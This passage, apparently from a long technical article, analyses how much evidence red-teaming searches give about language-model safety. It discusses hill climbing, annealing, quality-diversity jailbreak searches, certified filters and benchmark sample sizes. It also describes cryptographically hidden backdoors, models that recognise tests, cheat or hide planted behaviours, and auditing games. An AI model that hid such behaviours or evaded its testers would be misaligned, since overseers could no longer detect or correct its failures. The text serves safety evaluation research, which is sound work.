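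The attacker may also have a better search. Böhme limits the guarantee to failures that the tester's fuzzer can reach, and to attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's. On the digit classifier described earlier, for example, a different attack succeeded on almost every image that had survived 100 restarts.

Randomness in a model's replies is less of a problem. Böhme notes that standard statistical methods can handle tests with random results if the results are independent and the probabilities stay the same. A model that remembers earlier conversations would break this condition, so the tester should reset it before each run. A model update partway through the campaign would also break it.

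The greatest difficulty is that good red teams use successful attacks to find others, much as an adaptive fuzzer uses newly reached code to find more. An estimate of what remains unfound may be far too low if it ignores this. Such estimates work better for independent restarts of a fixed search, with each complete run counted as one observation.

A red team can partly check an estimate during the campaign. Lee and Böhme doubled the length of each fuzzing campaign and compared the estimate at the halfway point with how often later inputs reached new code. Similarly, a tester could estimate the missing mass from the first 500 restarts and count how many of the next 500 end in a new class. A large difference would show that the classes or the assumptions are unsuitable. Close agreement would support the estimate only for outcomes common enough to appear in a few hundred restarts. In the twenty-switch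 example, the prediction and the count would both be zero 98% of the time, even though the model has a failure.

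## Can a global search rule out a failure region?

A global search can rule out a failure region only if the tester also knows something about the model, such as a minimum size for its failure regions or a limit on how fast its harm score can change. A *global search* is one that can in principle reach any input, however far from the starting point. Several such methods are proven to succeed if they run for long enough, but most of these proofs give no useful limit on the chance of missing a failure after a given number of queries.

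### Random search

Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, proved a general theorem of this kind. In terms of climbing, their search draws a candidate input at each step and never gives up its best input for a worse one. Let μ_k(A) be the probability that the k-th draw lands in a set of inputs A. The search reaches the highest-scoring region with a probability that approaches 1 if, for every set A with positive volume,

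(1 − μ₁(A)) × (1 − μ₂(A)) × (1 − μ₃(A)) × … = 0.

The product is the chance that every draw misses A. The proof takes A to be the highest-scoring region, which the search never leaves once it has found it. The chance that the search is still outside A after k draws is therefore at most the product of the first k factors, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

The theorem does not cover sets with no volume, because no search can be expected to find a single exceptional point on a continuous line. But there are finitely many prompts of a given length, so a search can give each one a positive probability, and the theorem then covers even a single failing prompt.

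Local search does not meet the condition. Solis and Wets note that for any local method it is easy to construct a function that traps it. A tester can make a local search global by sometimes drawing an input at random from the whole space, but the result depends on how often the search does this. Suppose the failure region fills 1% of the space and the local moves never reach it. If the search makes a random draw at step k with probability 1/k², it has a 98% chance of never finding the region. If the probability is 1/k, the condition holds and the search is certain to find the region eventually, but it needs about 10^130 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

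A finite bound on the number of draws requires a minimum probability of hitting the failure region. If every draw has at least probability m of landing there, the restart formula applies with m in place of p. A 95% chance of hitting the region at least once then takes at most about 3/m draws, so the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the region's probability.

That probability can fall very quickly as the number of variables grows. A region that covers half the range of each of 10 variables has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under uniform sampling, and finding it takes about 3,070 draws. With 100 variables, finding a region that covers half of each range takes about 4 × 10^30 draws.

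Solis and Wets acknowledge that testers seldom know a lower bound for m when they need random search. They also recall the mathematician L. C. W. Dixon's argument that someone could redraw even a smooth function in an unsampled area so that its best point lies there. This resembles the earlier identical-answers argument. Smoothness rules out a hidden peak only if there is a known limit on how steep the function can be.

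### Simulated annealing

*Simulated annealing* is hill climbing that sometimes steps downhill. At each step, the search picks a random neighbour and moves there if the score is at least as high. If the score is lower by Δ, it moves with probability e^(−Δ/T). The *temperature* T starts high and falls over time, so downhill moves become rarer. The name comes from annealing, in which a solid cools slowly and can settle into a low-energy state.

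Bruce Hajek proved in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) exactly how slowly the temperature has to fall. The condition depends on the depth of the worst trap, which Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis call d* in *Simulated Annealing* (1992). For each starting input, take the route to a global optimum on which the score falls least below its starting value. The largest of these falls is d*.

Suppose that the search's moves connect all inputs and that every move can be reversed. As the temperature falls to zero, the probability of being at a global optimum approaches 1 if and only if

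Σ e^(−d*/T(t)) = ∞,

where the sum runs over all steps t. Each term is roughly the chance of escaping the deepest trap in one attempt, and an infinite sum means that the search keeps escaping. Under the common schedule T(t) = d/ln t, the terms become t^(−d*/d). Their sum is infinite exactly when d is at least d*.

In the twenty-switch example, the deepest trap is all-on, which scores 0.60. Every route from there to all-off passes through a setting with one switch on, which scores 0.03, so d* is 0.57. A tester could not learn d* from a climb to all-on, because the climb looks the same in the model without the failure, where d* is zero.

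Even knowing d* would help a tester little here. With d = 0.57, the fastest cooling of this form that the theorem allows, the search needs more than 10^22 steps for a 95% chance of finding all-off. A random walk that ignores the score needs about 3.3 million steps, because the score doesn't pull it back towards all-on.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis make the same point more generally. The proved bound on the chance of a miss shrinks as a power of the number of steps with the logarithmic schedule, but exponentially at any fixed temperature, including an infinite one. The constants in these bounds are often larger than the number of inputs, so the analysis cannot show that annealing beats trying every input.

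Annealing has a provable advantage on some problems. Hajek studied one with N identical, independent parts, each with three settings. At a suitable temperature, annealing's expected time to solve it grows as a power of N, whereas the number of combinations is 3^N. Annealing also beats restarted local search on this problem. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review practical tests, which had mixed results. On the travelling-salesman problem, annealing did better than repeated runs of simple local searches but worse than a specialised method.

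### Bayesian optimisation and level sets

A Bayesian search uses the scores it has seen to build a statistical model of the harm score, then uses that model to choose the next input. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*. For each untested input x, it gives a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. In *level-set estimation*, the tester uses these numbers to map the failure region. One estimate is the set of inputs for which

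μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ,

where λ is the failure threshold and a larger β makes the estimate more cautious.

This approach supports a claim about untried inputs, but the claim depends on the *prior*, the assumptions made before testing about typical scores and how closely the scores of different inputs are related. If the prior is wrong, the search can give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the twenty-switch example, suppose the prior is that each switch adds a fixed amount to the score. The scores from one climb fit this perfectly, so the model predicts a score of 0 for all-off with almost no uncertainty, although the true score is 1.

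Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, tried to get a better prior by learning it from other AI models' scores. Their system, from Google DeepMind, assumes that these scores and the new model's come from the same Gaussian process. If earlier models tended to fail two questions together, the new model's failure on one raises the predicted chance that it will fail the other.

The main theorem in *ProEval* bounds the error in the model's estimated average score, but not the chance of a missed failure. Even the bound on the average is informative only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of test questions. A developer might have that many by counting every saved version of a model in training, but the experiments covered only 16 models.

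In one case study, Huang and colleagues found that including models with unlike patterns of failure in the prior could increase the error in the average by up to 100 times. The system therefore groups models with similar results and gives no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members. This can catch a model that behaves unusually on known questions, but it would not reveal a failure that none of the earlier models had and that those questions do not test.

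The basic search in *ProEval* picks the most uncertain input among those that satisfy the inequality above. It never tests an input that is very likely to be safe under the prior, so it does not meet Solis and Wets's condition. Adding occasional random draws would fix that, but the guarantee would then come from those draws.

A good prior can still make failures much faster to find. Huang and colleagues had one model write 100 test questions per run for another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted wrong answers rather than harmful replies. On mathematics problems, up to 31.3% of the guided questions caused errors, against 7.3% without guidance. On a test of everyday reasoning, the error rate was 26.0% to 40.3% across the guided versions and 30.3% without guidance, so guidance did not always help.

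### Searches that look for variety

*Quality-diversity* methods keep many different attacks instead of pursuing only the highest harm score. They address the repetitiveness described earlier, which *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) and Lin and colleagues also report in automated searches. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible attacks into cells and stores the highest-scoring attack found in each. It randomly changes a stored attack, identifies the new attack's cell, and keeps the new attack if it scores higher than the one stored there.

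The designer decides what the cells mean. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), each cell pairs an attack strategy with a way of encoding the request, which makes the results easier for defenders to sort. Researchers usually report the *coverage* of such searches, which is the share of cells that hold at least one attack.

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirectly they made their request and how much authority the writer claimed. It gave five searches 15,000 queries each and counted a cell as a failure if its highest harm score was above 0.5. The table shows the results for the model GPT-OSS-20B.

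| Search | Cells covered | Cells with a failure | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 0.8% | 3 | 0.97 |
| Word-by-word optimiser (GCG) | 34.7% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Attacker model with a tree of revisions (TAP) | 25.6% | 68 | 1.00 |
| Attacker model without a tree (PAIR) | 63.2% | 73 | 1.00 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.3% | 146 | 1.00 |

The word-by-word optimiser covered about 217 cells and found no failure. Random prompts covered only five cells and found failures in three of them. MAP-Elites covered about as many cells as the optimiser and found 146 failures. A search with high coverage can therefore find no failures when many exist, even on a small map.

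On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites covered 72% of the cells and found no failure, and Munshi and colleagues classified the entire map as safe. But about 173 cells remained empty. The highest score in every search they ran on that model was also exactly 0.50, which is the threshold. The other searches found no failures either, which supports the result, but the classification would change if a score of 0.50 counted as a failure.

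Full coverage would not rule out a failure region either. Prompts in the same cell can differ in subject, language and wording, and the archive keeps only the best prompt the search found for each cell.

#### What coverage can bound

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, worked out which conclusions follow from coverage. They studied models that score each step of a maths solution, and looked for edits that made the solution wrong but raised its score. An edit's severity is how much it raises the score, and a cell's severity is that of its worst edit.

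Suppose developers have repaired a share ρ of the cells and can prove that the severity in each repaired cell is at most ε. Then at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can have a severity above ε. The average severity also has a bound, which depends on how severe the unrepaired cells can be. But ρ alone doesn't bound the severity of the worst cell, because that cell may be unrepaired.

In a simulation with 576 cells, Shihab and Afrin knew the severity of every cell, and the worst severity was 1 at the start. They ran MAP-Elites and set the severity of each cell it covered to nearly zero.

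| Cells covered | Worst severity left |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not change the worst case. At 99.8% coverage, only one cell remained unrepaired, and it was still far worse than the repaired cells.

Even the bound on the share of bad cells is hard to obtain in practice. It requires an upper limit on the severity in each repaired cell, but a search gives only a lower limit, because it may have missed a worse edit in the same cell. In their tests on real models, Shihab and Afrin attacked again after the repair. They describe this as evidence for an upper limit but not a proof.

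#### Searches that follow weaknesses

Closed-loop red-teaming uses each result to choose what to test next. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft Research in which one model, the Challenger, writes tests and another, the Judge, scores the replies. The system first runs one test in each of 12 risk categories, then mostly pursues the weaknesses it finds. For each category, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), where f is the number of failures in n tests, and it selects the category with the highest draw.

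Under this rule, a category's chance of selection never falls to zero, so the system would eventually return to every category. It may never try some prompts within a category, though, because its choice of prompts depends on the Challenger's tendencies. In a real run, the test budget also runs out too early to rely on that eventual return. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures. Of the remaining 87, 58 went to two categories, so the other ten averaged about four tests each, including the first 12 tests. If a category passes four independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 50%.

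The failure rate depended heavily on the Challenger, the model that writes the tests. Across seven Challengers with the same target, Kimi K2.6, the average rate ranged from 12.7% to 57.8%. The most successful Challenger's rate levelled off, moving only from 57.73% at 225 cases to 57.83% at 285, but a stable rate does not show that few kinds of failure remained to be found. Zhang and colleagues warn that a risk score of zero does not prove a capability safe, and they claim no bound on undiscovered failures.

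### Clearing the space around a tested input

A bound on the worst case becomes possible if the tester knows how steep the harm score can be. Suppose the score f changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y).

Mathematicians call this a *Lipschitz* condition. If f(x) is m below the failure threshold, testing x rules out a failure at every input less than m/L away. For example, if L is 2 and x scores 0.2 below the threshold, no input less than 0.1 away from x can fail.

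A tester can try to cover the whole space with such cleared areas. Shihab and Afrin prove that, for their reward models, if every tested attack has a severity of at most ε and every possible attack lies within r of a tested one, the worst severity is at most ε + Lr, whereas a coverage percentage doesn't bound the worst case.

The number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If the search space is a cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, a test that clears a radius of 0.1 clears a box with sides of 0.2. Five boxes fit along each side of the cube, so covering it takes 5^d tests in d dimensions. Fewer tests can't cover it, because each box fills only 1/5^d of the volume.

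| Dimensions | Boxes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10^69 |

Munshi and colleagues' two-dimensional map would be easy to cover, but distance on it is a poor measure of differences in subject or wording, so a reliable L might not exist. They also use a tool that represents each prompt as a list of 768 numbers. That could separate prompts much better, but covering a 768-dimensional cube would take about 10^537 boxes.

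The limit L may also be too large to help. Neighbouring cells on the map are 0.04 apart. If the score rose from 0.2 to 0.9 between two of them, L would have to be at least 17.5, and a test that scored 0.2 would rule out failures only within a radius of less than 0.02. Munshi and colleagues do report that small changes could switch GPT-OSS-20B between low and high harm scores.

### Proofs about a neural network

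A tester who can read a model's weights can calculate limits on its outputs for a whole set of inputs at once. *Branch-and-bound verification* does this in three steps:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the harm score for every input in the set.
2. If the bound is below the threshold, the whole set is clear.
3. Otherwise, split the set into smaller parts and repeat the calculation for each. If a part contains an actual failure, stop and report it.

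A tiny network shows how splitting helps. Many networks use units that output max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let the score be max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and let the threshold be 1.5. Each term can be as large as 1, so the first bound is 2, which is too high to clear the set. The bound is loose because both terms cannot be 1 at once. If the verifier splits the set at zero, one term is zero in each half and the bound drops to 1, so two calculations clear infinitely many inputs.

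Verification can take a lot of computation because of the splits. If k units could each be on or off, there may be up to 2^k combinations to check, although good bounds often eliminate many at once. Bounds also tend to get looser from layer to layer, which makes large networks harder to verify.

The proof also needs an exact definition of failure. A changed label is enough for an image classifier, but verifying a language model would require a formula for harm. If that formula is a judge model, the proof applies to whatever the judge classifies as harmful, even where the classification is wrong.

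### Certified smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* produces a limit on steepness instead of trying to find one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a new one that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, which must be above one half, nothing within a distance of

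σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. The tester has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, the certified radius at that confidence would be only about 3.8σ.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original, and only around one input. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the classifier less accurate. A certificate shows that the answer stays the same, but that answer may still be wrong.

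Text needs a different approach because normal noise can't be added to a word. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter that screens prompts before they reach a model. To protect against harmful requests with up to 20 extra tokens at the end, the filter checks the full prompt, then removes 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, checking after each removal. It blocks the prompt if it judges any version harmful. One of the 21 versions must be the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, it will block the prompt whichever tokens the attacker added.

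With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this certified about nine in ten of the harmful requests tested. For each of those, 21 checks rule out a failure across all the possible endings, which are too many for a search to try. The proof relies on how the attack is built, not on an efficient search of the endings.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, or a harmful request that the filter doesn't recognise in its plain form. Wider guarantees of this type quickly require much more computation. If the attacker could scatter up to five extra tokens anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, the filter would have to check about 79 million versions. It is unclear what the largest certified language-model setting is as of late 2026, or whether any certificate covers a large model's replies to arbitrary prompts.

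### Limits on every search

Without some knowledge of the model, no search method has an advantage over another. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that if all possible score functions on a finite set are equally likely, any two searches that never repeat a query perform equally well on average. Under that assumption, hill climbing, annealing and random guessing have the same chance of finding a high score within a given number of queries.

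This is because, under this assumption, the scores already seen give no information about the rest. Real models do have patterns that a search can use. On Llama-3-8B, for example, Munshi and colleagues found failures in 370 of the 394 cells they covered. But the theorem does mean that a global search has an advantage only if its assumptions match the model. Patterns among the failures it has found may not extend to an isolated failure.

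Counting shows how unlikely a search is to find an isolated failure. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produces about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. Suppose exactly one string causes a failure, every string is equally likely to be that one, and all the others get the same score. A search that makes m different queries then has a probability of about m/10^94 of finding the failure, however it chooses them. Even a search that had made a billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have a chance of less than one in 10^67. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about computational hardness. Like the earlier identical-answers argument, it applies to a tester who sees only replies.

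Someone can also hide a failure behind a secret key, as in the trapdoor construction described earlier, and such a failure can lie close to almost every input. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest developer who trains a classifier for someone else and can add a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change its answers. The developer can use the key to alter almost any input slightly and get a different answer. An efficient tester who lacks the key and can only query the classifier has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which it differs from an honest version.

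The construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks the small details of the input for a valid signature and behaves normally if there is none. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor without the key would mean forging a signature, so the result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

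This result covers every efficient way of choosing queries, so a better search cannot get around it. A tester who can read the classifier's code might notice the signature check. But under a further assumption from lattice cryptography, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor in one training method even from a tester who sees all the weights and the training data. In both constructions someone plants the backdoor on purpose, and neither implies that ordinary training creates failures this well hidden.

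## How much evidence of safety is a failure-free search?

A clean result can make it less likely that a model has a failure region, but it can't prove that there is none. How much less likely depends mainly on the *detection probability*, the chance that the search finds a failure if a failure region of a stated kind exists. A clean result is strong evidence against such a region when this probability is high, but almost no evidence when it is low.

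### Updating on a clean result

Let π be the probability, before the search, that the failure region exists, and let q be the detection probability. Suppose also that a model without the region always produces a clean result. The search then comes back clean either because the region exists and the search misses it, with probability π(1 − q), or because there is no such region, with probability 1 − π. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the region exists after a clean result is the probability of a miss divided by the total probability of a clean result:

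π(1 − q) / (1 − πq).

If the probability π that a failure exists is 50% before the search, a failure-free search lowers it to 9% when q, the chance of finding an existing failure, is 0.9, but only to 47% when q is 0.1. In the twenty-switch example, a search with a thousand restarts has about a 2% chance of finding the failure, so finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to 49.5%.

The starting probability matters as much as the search. If π is 99% and q is 0.9, a clean result still leaves a 91% chance that a failure exists. For the claim that some prompt makes a large language model behave harmfully, the record of earlier models suggests a π close to 1, and one clean search should barely lower it. A narrower claim, such as that a universal jailbreak exists that experts could find in 100 hours, may have a lower π and a q that testers can measure. A clean result therefore means little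 unless the tester states which kind of failure the search was for.

A clean result also changes which failures are likely to remain. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of having an easy-to-find failure, which the search finds 90% of the time, a 25% chance of having a hard-to-find failure, which the search finds 10% of the time, and a 50% chance of having neither. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a failure falls from 50% to 33%, and nine-tenths of that 33% is the hard-to-find failure. A second clean search of the same kind lowers the chance of a failure only to 29%.

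### Shared blind spots

The extreme case is a failure that none of the campaigns can find. Suppose that, if the failure region exists, there is a probability b that every campaign is blind to it, and that otherwise each campaign finds it independently with probability q. The chance that k campaigns all miss it is

b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^k.

This never falls below b, however many campaigns the tester runs. If π is 50% and b is 0.2, the probability that the region exists cannot fall below 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one in six. The table shows this for q = 0.5.

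| Clean campaigns | Chance that the region exists, no shared blind spot | With a shared blind spot of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

One source of shared blind spots is the threat model, the list of harms, attacks and settings that a test covers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated attackers find more failures than people within the threat model that a benchmark fixes. But it notes that the people who use the AI model may differ from the population the threat model was written for, and compares this to drug trials that excluded women. A larger trial with the same exclusion would not have revealed how the drugs affected women.

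A shared judge can have the same effect. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined automatic detectors of AI agents' behaviour and found one type of behaviour that a detector's rule could not represent. It made up between 10% and 85% of the classifiable fault events. More runs with the same detector would not have revealed that behaviour.

Models may also behave better in every campaign because they recognise that they are being tested. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* summarises a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which four Claude models never sabotaged research unprompted. When asked afterwards, every model classified all the sabotage transcripts as evaluations. This doesn't show that the models would have acted differently in real use.

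In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code to make its tests more realistic. Their measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. In that case, at least, unrealistic tests do not seem to have hidden much cheating.

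### How many prompts a benchmark needs

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates when a clean benchmark result is good evidence of safety, in reply to some critics who conclude from such problems that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the first, prompts of the tested kind produce harm at a rate p. Under the second, the rate is half that, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For n independent prompts, this is

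Λ = ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n.

A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by Λ, so a smaller Λ is stronger evidence of safety. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, Λ is 0.77 if p is 1 in 1,000, and a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 43%. If p is 1 in 100, Λ is 0.07, and a clean result lowers that probability from 50% to about 7%.

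The table gives the number of prompts that Kaur calculates for several standards of evidence.

| Standard | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result halves the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Model with rate p passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Clean result divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
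| Clean result divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second standard is the rule of three. The eight test suites that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts, so the largest has enough prompts to meet every standard for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but too few to meet any of them for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

The developer should release the model only if Λ is at most 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. With even odds and an L of 100, Λ must be 0.01 or less, which is the last row of the table. A shared blind spot of 0.2 would make this standard impossible to meet, because Λ could not fall below 0.2.

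#### The boundary

The number of prompts needed is roughly −2 ln Λ/p, so it grows in inverse proportion to the harm rate. If a tester can afford at most N prompts, no clean benchmark can reach a given Λ when the rate is below about

−2 ln Λ / N.

With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if p is below about 1 in 72,000, or divide them by 100 if p is below about 1 in 11,000. Kaur does not claim to know which harms are this rare, but argues that for any that are, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

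The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and queries have become cheap. The automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers described earlier made 660,000 queries for $330. But those queries depended on one another, and the formula requires independent ones. The constraint may be how many independent prompts a tester can write.

A more sensitive judge can also help by flagging borderline replies, which raises the harm rate p and may bring a category back above the boundary. The result then applies to a broader kind of failure that includes those borderline replies.

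#### What the calculation assumes

These numbers compare a harm rate with half that rate. With 458 prompts, a model that fails 1 time in 100 produces a clean result 1% of the time, and one that fails 1 time in 200 does so 10% of the time. A clean result therefore divides by ten the odds that the model has the higher rate rather than the lower one, but even the better model would show at least one failure 90% of the time. If the alternative were a model that never fails, 230 prompts would be enough for the same tenfold change.

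The comparison also affects one of the paper's more surprising claims, that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure. For 520 prompts and a p of 1 in 100, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the worse model would fail about five times. p has to be between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 for one failure to count against the model and a clean result to count more strongly in its favour. A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, while a clean result gives almost no information about whether it is.

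The calculation treats prompts as independent, but benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request. As an approximate correction, Kaur suggests dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 153 independent prompts.

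Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumed, because few developers publish them. The conclusion that current benchmarks are adequate for a harm rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10,000 is more reliable than any exact percentage. It applies only to the kinds of prompt in the benchmark, which may differ from those the model receives in use.

### Why a campaign counts as one trial

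In an adaptive *campaign*, each probe may depend on earlier results. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last reply, has therefore run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each probe as a trial.

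A single campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign produces a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if the model's risk is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of one clean campaign is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The earlier formula for updating on a clean result assumes q₀ = 0. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

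| Search | Trials | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence from a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 520 prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.38 bits |
| Discriminating campaign | 1 campaign | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 bits |
| Undiscriminating campaigns | 5 campaigns | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.92 bits |

The values of q₁ and q₀ are illustrations, not measurements. At these rates, one discriminating campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts, and more than five undiscriminating campaigns. All six campaigns have a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model, but the undiscriminating ones succeed almost as often against an acceptable model, so a clean result from them does little to show whether the model is unsafe or acceptable. If q₁ and q₀ were equal, a clean result would provide no evidence.

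An attack success rate is therefore not enough to judge how much evidence a search provides. Testers usually report how often an attack works on vulnerable models, which is at best an estimate of q₁, but a reader also needs q₀.

The evidence from several campaigns adds up only if they are independent. Kaur notes that if a model recognises tests and adopts a single policy for all of them, that policy limits the total information, however many tests there are. With a shared blind spot of 0.2 and no false alarms, any number of clean campaigns together provide at most 2.32 bits, less than the discriminating campaign in the table provides. It is still unknown whether adaptive searches could find rare harms with far fewer trials than the benchmark formula requires.

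### Measuring detection with planted failures

A tester can't measure q by counting natural failures, because nobody knows how many the search has missed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason to train misbehaviour into models on purpose. A *planted failure* provides a known answer, and a tester can use it as follows:

1. Make several copies of a model, plant a failure in some of them, and leave the others without one.
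2. Check that each planted failure really occurs.
3. Give all the copies to searchers who don't know which are which, with the same methods and budget as in a real search.
4. Estimate q₁ as the share of planted failures they find and q₀ as the share of the other copies they wrongly flag.

A test with only a few planted failures leaves q₁ very uncertain. If a search finds three out of three, the 95% lower confidence limit on q₁ is only 37%. To show with the same confidence that q₁ is at least 90%, the search would have to find 29 out of 29.

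#### A test for attacks on image classifiers

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a planted-failure test for the attacks that researchers use to evaluate image defences. For each test image, it works like this:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image that stay well within the permitted change, and at least one copy altered by exactly the maximum amount.
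2. Run all the copies through every layer of the defended classifier except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the slightly altered copies one label and the maximally altered copies another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier. A maximally altered copy is a permitted image with a different label, so at least one adversarial example certainly exists.
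5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to see how easy the planted failure is to find.

The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs a score of at least 0.95 to pass. Most layers of the defence stay the same, so whatever hindered the attack on the original classifier should also hinder it in the test.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences that stronger attacks have now broken. The original attack failed the test for eleven of them. For one defence, the score was 0.04. The researchers found that the evaluation code let part of the model change during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

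Another defence included a detector that rejected suspicious images, but the original attack didn't account for it. For such defences, the researchers run the test twice. The attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts in the first version and one that it rejects in the second. The original attack scored 0.26 on the first and 0.63 on the second. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

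Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the first, the attack worked, but it was set to change the classifier's predicted label rather than to make the prediction wrong. If the classifier was already wrong, the attack could correct its mistake. The test could not reveal this error because its new classifier is always right before the attack begins. In the second, the planted failures were too easy to find, and random changes found them more than 75% of the time.

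The test can also be too hard. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random changes then succeed nearly as often, passing means little. Four of the attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, so an attack with a low score can still find failures, but a clean result from it is unreliable. A high score isn't enough to make a clean result reliable, as the two false passes show.

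Zhang and colleagues later applied the test to the original attack on the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, and the attack passed on only 60% of inputs. If the defence's developers had run the test, they would have had reason to doubt the attack before anyone designed a stronger one.

#### Language models with hidden behaviours

For language models, the test is usually an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to identify it. In an early game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. People can't play the same game twice, so researchers have since used AI agents as auditors.

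Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that an agent working alone solved the same game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the gain from many runs was modest. This may be because agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses or because the system could not always identify the right answer. A separate red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

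*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of planted failures. The researchers trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess, and checked that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the behaviour in each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

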